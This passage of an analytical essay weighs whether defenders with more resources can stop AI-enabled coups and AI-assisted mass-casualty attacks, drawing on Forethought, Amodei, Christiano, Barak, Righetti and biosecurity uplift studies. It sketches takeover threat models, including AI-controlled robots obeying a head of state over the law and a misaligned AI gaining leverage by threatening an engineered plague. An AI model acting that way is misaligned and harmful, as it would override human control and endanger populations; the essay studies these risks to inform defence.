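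Sometimes the people with the resources may not want to fight. In Amodei's scenario of rival autocratic blocs, no ruler has much reason to free the others' subjects, and the subjects have no powerful AI of their own. A balance of power between governments therefore satisfies the first two premises without protecting the people those governments rule.

### When the attacker commands the defenders

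The premise about resources depends on attackers and defenders being separate groups. In the cases that most worry Forethought and Amodei, the attacker is already in charge of people and machines that are counted as defenders in the argument.

Forethought expects the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup to be heads of state, military officials and the heads of leading AI projects. Amodei, who heads an AI company himself, ranks the actors that concern him in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies. Every actor on both lists already has either political power or unusual access to AI.

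Suppose a country has 30% of the world's advanced AI. If a few officers plot against its government, the defenders have that 30%. If the head of state leads the plot instead and can direct all of the country's AI, the attacker has it from the start. Foreign countries still have the other 70%, but the people best placed to intervene have lost the AI they would have used to stop the plot.

Forethought notes that even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or go on strike. AI that does their jobs could remove this check. Forethought imagines a country that, during a crisis with a foreign rival, buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances obey illegal orders, including orders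 that help to carry out a coup.

An executive or official could also obtain exclusive access to the most capable systems, perhaps by citing security. Forethought thinks the risk would be highest if a single project were far ahead, but still serious if several companies were level. Competition between companies keeps any one of them from having the only capable AI, but it doesn't stop a president from filling the army with AI systems that obey the president.

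A domestic coup could also make a runaway advantage more likely. Forethought doubted that one country could outgrow the world mainly because that country's companies would keep selling technology abroad. A small group that had seized the government and was using obedient AI to run it could forbid those sales. If its country or bloc also had more than half of the world's resources, the mathematics of coalitions would favour the group over everyone trying to resist it.

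Amodei wants democracies to arm themselves with AI and hopes that a coalition of the United States and its allies will become dominant and contain the autocracies. He compares such democracies to an immune system, which is necessary but can turn on the body. His greatest fear is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". A dominant coalition would have less to fear from rival states, but anyone who took control of it would face much weaker opposition from outside.

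### Weak actors, rivals and incumbents

The defender argument is most convincing against weak actors. A small group using publicly available AI has no capability that governments lack, and it starts with far fewer resources. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model will reach other companies and eventually open models, so that fewer people could disrupt important digital systems at a politically opportune moment. That might help bring down a government. The group would then have to hold power against opponents with the same tools, and it would need a great deal more to control other countries. Such a group therefore seems very unlikely to gain lasting control of the world unless it steals a model well ahead of everyone else's or secretly controls the AI that others rely on.

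When rivals are of similar strength, the defender argument depends on how quickly the gap between them changes. If technology keeps spreading and the followers act early, neither side should be able to dominate. But a lead of months could be enough to dominate if AI improves itself quickly and the leader can keep its advances secret. A forecaster should look at how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far behind the followers are before relying on today's shares of world output.

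Incumbents are the hardest case for the defender argument. Other countries may still prevent an incumbent from ruling the world if together they have enough capable AI and are willing to use it. They are much less likely to rescue the incumbent's own population. There, the outcome may depend on whether soldiers, officials and engineers can still refuse orders, and on whether the AI systems that replace them follow the law when orders conflict with it.

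## Testing the defender argument against destruction

A small group using publicly available AI has very little chance of ruling the world, but it might not need to overpower anyone to destroy it. Such groups seemed the least dangerous in a contest for control, but they could be among the most dangerous when the aim is destruction, so the premises that made them look harmless need to be tested separately for this case.

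### A prize that can disappear

Suppose that 99 groups of equal size want the world to go on and one group wants to end it. All 100 have equally capable AI that does what they ask. The 99 groups also have 99% of the resources, so the defender argument's premises about AI and resources both hold.

The premise that control is contested no longer applies. The hundredth group isn't trying to take anyone's territory, money or votes, so the others don't see themselves losing any of these and may have no obvious moment to start resisting. The premise that influence follows resources fails completely, because if the hundredth group succeeds even once, a group with 1% of the resources has decided the outcome for everyone.

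Taylor's theorems about majorities assume a fixed prize, but destruction puts the prize at risk. If the hundredth group has a probability q of destroying the prize, its expected value falls from 1 to 1 − q, which is the most the other 99 groups can expect to share. If q is 30%, they can expect at most 70% of the prize, even though they own 99% of the resources. Extra resources help only if they reduce q, and the theorems put no limit on q.

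Copying the attacker's strategy doesn't make q smaller either. Copying makes sense when the strategy is to gather money or allies. If the strategy is to start a plague, 99 more groups starting plagues would leave all the groups equal but with nothing.

Defenders could still copy the attacker's preparations, for example by learning which pathogens are most dangerous. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short post about misaligned AI, argues that defenders need broadly all the capabilities of the systems they defend against, because both sides have to understand the same weaknesses. People who write malware could work in computer security if their motives changed, and security experts could write malware. But the two sides use their understanding of these weaknesses for different tasks, and the defender argument doesn't show that the defenders' task is as easy as the attacker's.

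### The exceptions that Christiano listed

Christiano offered the strategy-stealing assumption as a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail. Three of them bear directly on destruction: human fragility, bargaining and recklessness.

Human fragility matters because people have to stay alive, if only to work out what they want and tell their AI systems. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips can pursue it without living humans. In Christiano's example, such an AI could gain an advantage over humans by threatening to release an engineered plague or by wrecking ecosystems they rely on. He adds that machines might instead be the more vulnerable side, since they depend on complicated infrastructure.

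This exception needs some adjustment for misuse, because a terrorist is as fragile as anyone else. Attackers have an advantage only if they have protected themselves or don't mind dying. A conqueror with a vaccine might meet the first condition, and a doomsday cult might meet the second.

The bargaining failure arises when a minority uses destruction as a threat. Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it would be threatening to destroy a world that is mostly its own.

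A minority that threatens destruction could win a modest demand even if it is probably bluffing. Suppose the majority values its present position at 99 and believes the minority would carry out the threat with probability p. Refusing is then worth 99 × (1 − p) to the majority. Giving up half the world leaves it with 50, so it does better by giving in if p is above roughly one half. If the minority asks for only 10 points, the majority keeps 89 and does better by giving in once p passes about 10%.

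The calculation leaves out that giving in to one extortionist encourages others, so the majority has a reason to build a reputation for refusing. The threat also works only if the majority believes it, and people who hope to enjoy half the world have a strong reason not to destroy it. The most believable threats might come from people who don't seem to care whether they survive, but those people are also less likely to want anything the majority can give them. The majority can't bargain with the cult that makes no demands. In every version the leverage comes from the ability to destroy, so a majority that could reliably prevent destruction would not need to bargain.

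Reckless actors have options that more careful ones can't copy. For example, a government that doesn't much care whether the world survives can pursue a dangerous but useful technology without the precautions that slow its rivals down. Christiano didn't expect this to matter much, because he thought it much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone, but he didn't think they were rare enough to make accidents the bigger risk. He noted that this depended on the technology and could change.

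That may be a good reason to worry less about recklessness, but it's hardly reassuring about destruction as a whole. Accidents look like the smaller problem compared with people deliberately trying to kill everyone, and no defender can stop those people by copying what they do.

### Stopping the minority instead

Christiano's fallback argument is that a majority can stop a minority without imitating it. If some people plan a plague, the 99% can forbid it, look for anyone who tries and arrest them.

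This is how societies deal with most violence, and it's a sensible answer, but it's a different argument because it relies on prevention rather than matching. A group can match a rival mainly by looking after its own growth, whereas preventing an attack requires the majority to find the attackers, agree on what to do about them and act in time. The majority could fail at any of these even if it were far ahead in money, computing power and AI.

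Amodei gives an example of a neglected precaution. Companies that make genetic material to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. When he wrote in January 2026, no US federal rule required this screening, and an MIT study had found that 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The people who would be safer with screening far outnumber those who might exploit its absence and have far more money, but these advantages don't protect them until someone makes screening a rule and enforces it.

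### What prevention requires

Defenders first have to detect the plan, because they can't arrest a plotter they don't know about. By contrast, a country that keeps up with its rivals gets some protection even from those it hasn't noticed. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* compares attacking to proving that at least one vulnerability exists, and defending to proving that there are none. Security services therefore need skills that terrorists don't need, such as tracking suspects.

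Capable attackers can stay hidden for a long time. Amodei mentions Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. AI could help investigators notice patterns that people would miss. It could also let an attacker work with fewer accomplices, and accomplices are often the people who reveal a plot.

Defenders also have to protect people who own very little. A bloc with 99% of the world's resources might contain a much smaller share of the world's people, and a disease can keep circulating among those outside it. To prevent mass death, defenders would have to protect billions of people, including those in countries with weak health systems. Preventing extinction might require protecting only enough people to rebuild, which would be easier, but there would still be a global catastrophe if defenders protected only that many.

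Speed is a separate problem. A defender who is slow to match a rival's growth may have years to catch up, but a contagious disease spreads by itself while people are working out what it is. AI might help design a treatment in days, but people would still have to test, make and deliver it.

Even a defender who detects a plot in time may lack the authority to stop it. Attackers can break the law, but a company's aligned AI can't legally search a stranger's laboratory, even if the laboratory's purchases look suspicious. Police can search it if they have grounds, but usually only in their own country. An army that attacks a laboratory abroad might start a war. Governments could give defenders wider powers, but that could produce the permanent surveillance state in Martin's story about fear of mass terror attacks.

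The last requirement is a way to deter people who may not fear death, and so may not fear retaliation. Amodei considers whether biological attacks might deter people for other reasons. An attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent individuals, and might take months of patience. He calls the possibility that these reasons would deter attackers the best objection to his worries about AI and bioweapons, and says he has rarely heard it raised.

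Still, Amodei considers it "very flimsy protection to rely on". Disturbed individuals can change their motives for any reason or none, and ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, are often willing to spend much time and effort. Even an extremely rare motive only has to arise once. He seems right, because these obstacles would probably reduce the number of attempts but give defenders no way to stop the person who goes ahead.

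### Biology and computer security

How well prevention works depends on the kind of attack. Amodei believes biology currently favours attackers. He expects much of the damage to happen before vaccination and treatment can reach enough people, unless the response is extremely quick, which it rarely is. He is more hopeful about computer security, where defence might keep up with AI-led attacks, or even get ahead of them, if people invest in it properly. He also thinks cyberattacks are much less likely than biological attacks to kill people, and certainly wouldn't kill on the same scale.

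Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a more detailed case for cyber defence in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He traces much of today's insecurity to ordinary problems of money and effort. Software companies have a more direct incentive to add features than to fix bugs, and many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff. If AI makes programming very cheap, companies no longer have to choose between features and bug fixes, and even a small charity can have software agents that install updates and monitor its network day and night.

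In the longer term, Barak expects AI to help with formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that software meets a specification. Defenders would then have less need to find every weakness, because a proof can rule out a whole category of attack. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* treats formal verification as the main exception to its thesis, since defenders who use it don't have to understand each possible attack. Barak accepts that new kinds of attack may succeed in the short run, because attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders.

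In computer security, defenders can also make direct use of a lead in AI. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave twelve technology partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, according to *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biodefence. The partners could then find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Once one engineer has written a repair, copying it to millions of machines takes almost no extra work.

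A head start like this helps only if people install the repairs before attackers catch up. In Fortune's *Anthropic Mythos cybersecurity capabilities highlight problem of AI's concentration of power* (2026), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says that a gap of roughly six months in raw capabilities does little to reduce the underlying risk. He is especially worried about models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. His warning is compatible with Barak's optimism, because Bengio is talking about the next few months and Barak about a world in which defenders have had time to use the same tools.

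Barak is less sure that the defender argument holds for biological weapons, because nobody can copy a vaccine into every human body overnight. He points out that attackers face physical problems too. They have to obtain materials, make the weapon and distribute it without anyone noticing, which helps to explain why such attacks are very rare while cyberattacks are common. But he thinks a lack of information may limit biological weapons more than other weapons of mass destruction, because many potential attackers may be able to get the materials and equipment. AI could remove that kind of limit.

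Barak and Amodei both want earlier detection, faster vaccines and better protective equipment, and Amodei adds research on cleaning indoor air. Some of these measures could work against many diseases at once, much as formal verification works against many attacks. Both also want AI companies to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Amodei thinks preventive safeguards like this will have to be the main line of defence until the technology improves. Barak expects open models to make it impossible to block access to dangerous advice permanently, so he treats refusals as temporary protection while other defences are built.

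An attacker who wants destruction can also choose which weakness to attack. A would-be ruler may have to win militarily, economically and politically, but a cult that only wants to destroy could succeed with one plague. Excellent computer security would not make up for poor protection against disease. A forecaster who averages the prospects for defence across several fields will probably be too optimistic, because the attacker can concentrate on the field where defence is weakest.

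### Good AI against bad AI

The most familiar reply to worries about misuse is that good AI will stop bad AI, a position associated with Yann LeCun. The journalist Billy Perrigo asked LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate built that goal into an AI system. In *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, Perrigo reports that LeCun answered "it's my good AI against your bad AI" and said that smarter, good systems would take the bad ones down. LeCun compared the good systems to police and armies.

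Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere and that many people already have access to "insanely powerful weapons". The comparison only partly supports his argument. A society can survive widespread gun ownership because each gunman can kill a limited number of people before somebody stops him, and people worry that AI might remove that limit.

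Perrigo asked about domination, and LeCun's answer fits that case fairly well. Disabling an AI system that is running a coup may end the coup, but disabling one that has helped somebody make a pathogen won't stop an outbreak that has already begun. Amodei makes the related point that even a few misaligned AI systems could use offense-dominant technologies, so having good systems on the other side might not always help.

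### The historical record

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) begins with an imaginary version of this dispute. One person warns that a single crazy individual with AI could destroy the world, and another replies that he can just ask his AI to make a vaccine. They disagree about the offense-defense balance, which is roughly the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending.

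Tabarrok answers with historical evidence. The share of the world's population that died in war each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but shows almost no long-run trend, even though weapons advanced from swords to airstrikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers haven't taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable change in biological attacks. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

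In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe welcomes the use of data but disputes that the data measure the offense-defense balance. Scholars usually define the balance for a particular pair of opponents and a particular territory, so there is no single balance for the whole world. War deaths are also a poor measure of the balance, because strong defences can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War.

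Treating the balance as one number can also hide the side effects of better defences. Suppose a state has a dangerous pathogen but won't use it because the disease would spread back to its own people. New vaccines and clean-air systems that protected them would also remove one of the state's reasons not to use the pathogen. These defences would still help against a terrorist group that had never cared about the disease spreading back.

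O'Keefe also points out that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. Stronger states have conquered or wiped out many societies, which gained nothing from the conqueror's later troubles. O'Keefe was writing about a misaligned AI that takes over, but the point is at least as strong for destruction, because a group that only wants to destroy doesn't need to keep control after its advantage fades.

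The death rates are less reassuring at the extremes. O'Keefe observes that no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but that later centuries each had several that did. A commenter on his post suggests instead that wars used to be local and now involve much of the planet at once. By the commenter's figures, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's population but barely affected the global total. If that is right, weapons may not have become much more destructive relative to defences. O'Keefe stresses that even the worst conflicts killed barely more than 1% of humanity, so past wars give no reason to think that a war that kills nearly everyone is likely.

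This record is also subject to survivorship bias when used to judge the risk of destruction. If a past war or plague had ended civilisation, nobody would be here to compile the record, so every long record comes from a world that survived. The sequencing figures measure only the cost of reading a genome, which is a small part of what a biological attack would require.

Tabarrok explains the stability by suggesting that attackers usually have to be defenders as well. An invading army has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need to keep their own computers secure, so a technology that makes attacking easier also creates trouble for the people who use it. This seems plausible for states and criminals, but weaker for attackers who aim at destruction. O'Keefe notes that it might not apply to an AI that poisons the atmosphere, since the AI doesn't need to breathe. Members of a doomsday cult do,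 but if they accept that they will die, they don't have to prepare a defence either.

*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* offers another reason to expect stability, based on what defenders are willing to spend. Suppose that $10,000 worth of drones could destroy an aircraft carrier worth $10 billion. The navy will pay for any defence that neutralises the drones and costs less than the carriers do, so it won't lose all its carriers. More defences become worth buying as the value of what an attack threatens increases.

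On this reasoning, the world should be willing to spend enormous sums to prevent a pandemic that could end civilisation. But a navy has a single budget and clear responsibility for protecting its carriers, and if it loses one, it can learn from the loss and protect the rest. Protection against a plague benefits everyone, including countries that don't pay for it, so each may wait for the others to act. The money also has to be spent before anyone has seen such an attack. The economic pressure towards defence is real, but it may come too late to prevent an attack from which civilisation can't recover.

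### Silent on one point, weaker on another

The strategy-stealing version of the defender argument concerns only how influence is divided in a world that survives. Even if it is correct, it gives no reason to expect the world to survive, so anyone who uses it to dismiss the risk of an engineered plague is misapplying it.

A looser version of the argument remains. People who want to prevent destruction have far more resources than those who want to cause it, so perhaps they will usually succeed. Barak gives the best reason to believe this. If intelligence depends on computing power, and good actors have much more computing power and use it wisely, they could predict an opponent's strategy and find moves the opponent doesn't know about, which could give defenders the advantage in many contests. Barak notes that even a much smarter player can't predict choices that an opponent makes at random,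 and defenders would also have to know that the opponent existed. Their AI might help them find opponents, but only if they were allowed to search for them.

In one respect, the defender argument is easier to make about destruction than about control. Presidents and chief executives may be tempted to seize power, but hardly any of them would want a plague. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. Rivals who would never agree on who should lead in AI could still agree to screen orders for genetic material.

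The looser argument is therefore weaker here than it was against a weak group seeking control, but the evidence doesn't refute it. It looks fairly good for computer security over the longer term. For biology, it relies on defences that Amodei thinks are too slow today and that Barak wants people to build while there is still time. Someone who has made a 90% cut to an estimate of misuse for seizing power because the defenders are stronger can't simply apply the same cut to misuse for destruction. That would need separate evidence about how often defenders would find and stop an attempt, and the attackers' share of the world's resources is very weak evidence of that.

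## Estimating the chance that an attacker gets through

Anyone who sets out to destroy the world with AI's help will probably fail. The police may find them, the weapon may not work, or they may lose interest. But defenders have to stop every serious attempt, and there may be many. An estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds therefore has to include both how many people try and how likely each of them is to succeed.

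### Many attackers, each unlikely to succeed

Suppose that N people attempt an attack every year, and that each succeeds with probability p, whatever happens to the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Over T years there are N × T attempts, so the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^(NT), and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt an attack each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Any one of them is almost certain to fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% in a year and 9.5% over ten years. The ten-year figure drops to about 4.9% if better defences halve each attacker's chance of success, or if the number of attackers halves.

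When the risk is small, it is roughly N × p × T. Ten people with a 1 in 1,000 chance each are about as dangerous as 1,000 people with a 1 in 100,000 chance each, or a single expert with a 1% chance. This approximation fails when the risk is high. If the expected number of successes is three, the chance of at least one is 95%, and halving p lowers it only to 78%.

N and p both depend on what counts as an attempt. If N includes everyone who asks a chatbot a sinister question, p has to be tiny, because most of those people will do nothing more. If N includes only skilled people who are already working on an attack, N will be far smaller and p far larger. Either definition can work, but combining the broad N with the high p would exaggerate the risk enormously.

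### When attempts are linked

The formula treats attempts as independent, but real attacks are not, partly because nobody knows p and whatever makes an attack hard for one person probably makes it hard for others. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody can carry out such an attack, and a 10% chance that each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 100,000, but with 1,000 attempts a year the ten-year risk is 6.3% instead of 9.5%. Attacks would succeed only in the second case, where more than one might get through.

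Years in which no attacker gets through also become evidence against the worse case. After ten such years, its probability falls from 10% to about 4%. This is somewhat reassuring about older technology but much less so about AI, because a model released next year could raise p for everyone at once.

Attempts also come in waves. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. News coverage of one attack might inspire others, as some studies suggest it does with mass shootings. But COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons. A failed attack might even lower the risk for a while, if it frightened governments into better security.

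The most important link for AI is between N and p. Righetti points out that people are more likely to try something they expect to work. A project that takes a year and has a 1% chance of success will attract fewer people than one that takes three months and has a 20% chance. AI that makes attacks easier could therefore also lead more people to attempt them.

Righetti modeled attacks by individuals and very small groups. If the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If instead the share who would try rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both shares rise to those levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

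### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some inventions might be so easy to misuse that a few willing people could ruin civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

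Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined world, hundreds of people might each destroy a city, so civilisation could be destroyed without any one person having to do it alone.

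Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would use a means of mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves, perhaps out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is a condition in which states can't reliably prevent crimes, the world can't reliably solve its shared problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population,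 or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Devastation in this sense need not be an existential catastrophe.

An attack that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if making one small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

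He also says that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, which seems to contradict the formula. He reasons that nobody knows whether a new technology would require one attacker, hundreds, or many thousands, and he treats each tenfold step in that range as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing people covers only about a third of a step on this logarithmic scale, so if the range spans three to six steps, it would make a difference in about 5% to 10% of cases.

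The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how hard it is to succeed. Bostrom describes a technology so easy to use that many people would succeed, and removing half of them would usually leave enough to cause disaster. When success is rare, each reduction in N or p lowers the risk almost in proportion. Bostrom accepts that a dangerous technology may at first require specialised equipment and training, and that vetting the staff of certain laboratories could then help considerably.

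For the later stage, he thinks the general solution is policing thorough enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. He imagines a society where everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. He largely sets aside the drawbacks. An obvious one is that this system would be extremely useful to anyone who wanted lasting control.

### Who would try

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest example of a group that wanted mass death and had the means to work towards it. According to Righetti, it turned to sarin gas only after failing with biological agents such as anthrax. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks, was a biodefence researcher, so he had the training the cult lacked. But anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. Theodore Kaczynski's hatred of modern technology led him to kill people with bombs. Some of Righetti's sources think Kaczynski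 and Aum Shinrikyo might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible to them.

Amodei argues that the ability and the motive to kill many people tend not to occur in the same person. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career to lose. The people most likely to want to kill strangers usually lack the discipline or skill. AI could change this by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a virologist. That could raise the chance that people who already want to kill will succeed, even if AI didn't make anyone more violent.

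By contrast, Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million laboratory biologists with doctorates would try to make a virus as a weapon in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 in a million other people. Biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible and have a better chance of carrying it out.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei discusses the wish to kill large numbers of people, whereas Righetti counts those who would spend at least a month on one particular way of doing it. A violent person with no training may never consider a virus because it seems impossible. If that is why the rate among non-experts is so low, AI could raise it. There are also far more non-experts than experts. Among people who could afford the equipment, Righetti counts about 150,000 biologists with doctorates, 20 million graduates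 in science and engineering, and 200 million others.

All these rates are very uncertain. Righetti estimates about 0.01 attempts per million people a year by counting past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic weapon, and about 0.1 by comparing such attacks to attempts to assassinate American presidents. Public records may also miss most plots. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told Righetti the true number was more than ten a year.

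Some evidence supports what Amodei called the best objection, that few bad actors would choose a biological attack or persist with it. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, and al-Qaeda and ISIS had their scientists work on weapons that don't spread from person to person, perhaps because a contagious disease would also reach their own side. But a lone attacker may have no side to protect.

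Righetti reports a survey in which biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) estimated that about 35% of lone biological attackers would keep working for three months, 15% for six months, 5% for a year and 1% for two years. Past terrorist plots suggest that attackers may persist longer than this, with between 5% and 45% lasting a year.

So impatience probably does prevent many attacks, but AI could erode that protection. If AI shortened a project from a year to three months, the survey's figures imply that seven times as many people would persist to the end, even if none of them became more skilful. Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he worries about the chances adding up over millions of people and a few years.

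Skilled users have also shown recent signs of risky behaviour. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, of scientists using its Claude chatbot for biological research with potentially dangerous applications. These cases don't add five attackers to N, because asking a dangerous question doesn't prove a wish to kill. They do show that a filter designed only for novices would sometimes target the wrong people.

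### What happens when novices get help from AI

Early studies mostly examined whether AI helped people write a plan for an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes one in which three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might carry out a biological attack. The study didn't compare them with students who had no chatbot. RAND then ran an experiment with 45 participants, in teams randomly assigned to use the internet either alone or with a chatbot. The plans made with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also stresses that knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs.

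A much more demanding test took place in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together represented the work of building a virus, using harmless substitutes and without instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet.

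Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes, this result is compatible with AI having made success anywhere from about four times less likely to 2.6 times more likely. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

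This is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements from about the same time suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's pooled results are consistent with a doubling but make a tripling look unlikely.

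Neither 5.2% nor 6.6% is an estimate of p. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to hide from anyone, and never had to turn their work into a weapon. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined attacker might continue for much longer.

The trial also tested models that are now well out of date. In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND published a new analysis of the participants' conversations with the chatbots, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It found that the chatbots had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. If following bad advice was part of the reason the novices failed, future novices could do considerably better, though a better chatbot might not help them much if the problem was clumsiness.

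Gains from AI are already much clearer on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level on such tasks with AI's help. Hong and colleagues found no comparable gain in laboratory work. Success on computer tasks is therefore a poor substitute for p, though it is a useful warning that one barrier is getting lower.

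Newer assessments test whether AI can do more of the work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's November 2026 tests of its latest models. In one, the model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it had to carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. If an AI could run an automated laboratory, its user's clumsiness would matter less. The trial of novices couldn't address that possibility, but these tests bear on it. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) discusses how far such evaluations are from an estimate of actual danger. Someone still has to judge how many people would use the capability and what else might stop them.

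### From capability to annual risk

Righetti built a model to make that judgment explicit. He starts by estimating that about 89,000 people could make a known virus and get past practical obstacles. He then estimates how many of them would try, how likely a release is to start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, and how many would die. He arrives at a 0.15% chance a year of such an epidemic, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

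Righetti uses a very small N and a large p in the formula. He expects a capable attacker about once a century and gives each one about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic. He doesn't count the thousand attackers I invented, because he has already excluded everyone who would give up or fail in the laboratory.

Righetti then supposes that AI without additional safeguards enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, and also helps attackers plan. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, to 981,000. The annual risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. If nothing else changed, the ten-year risk would rise from about 1.5% to 10%.

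The largest survey of experts on the question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which consulted 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

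Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. The experts may have assumed that a model this good at the test would also be very useful in a laboratory, so their real estimate may not now be 1.5%. The trial of novices gives a reason to doubt that assumption.

In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's results. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest off, with a median of 40%. After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to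 0.2%.

Experts have therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in practice. Someone who remembers only one of these mistakes will adjust their estimate in the wrong direction.

| Forecast | Event | Annual risk without the change | Supposed change in AI | Annual risk with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | A lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 | 0.15% | It teaches laboratory skills and helps with planning | About 1% |
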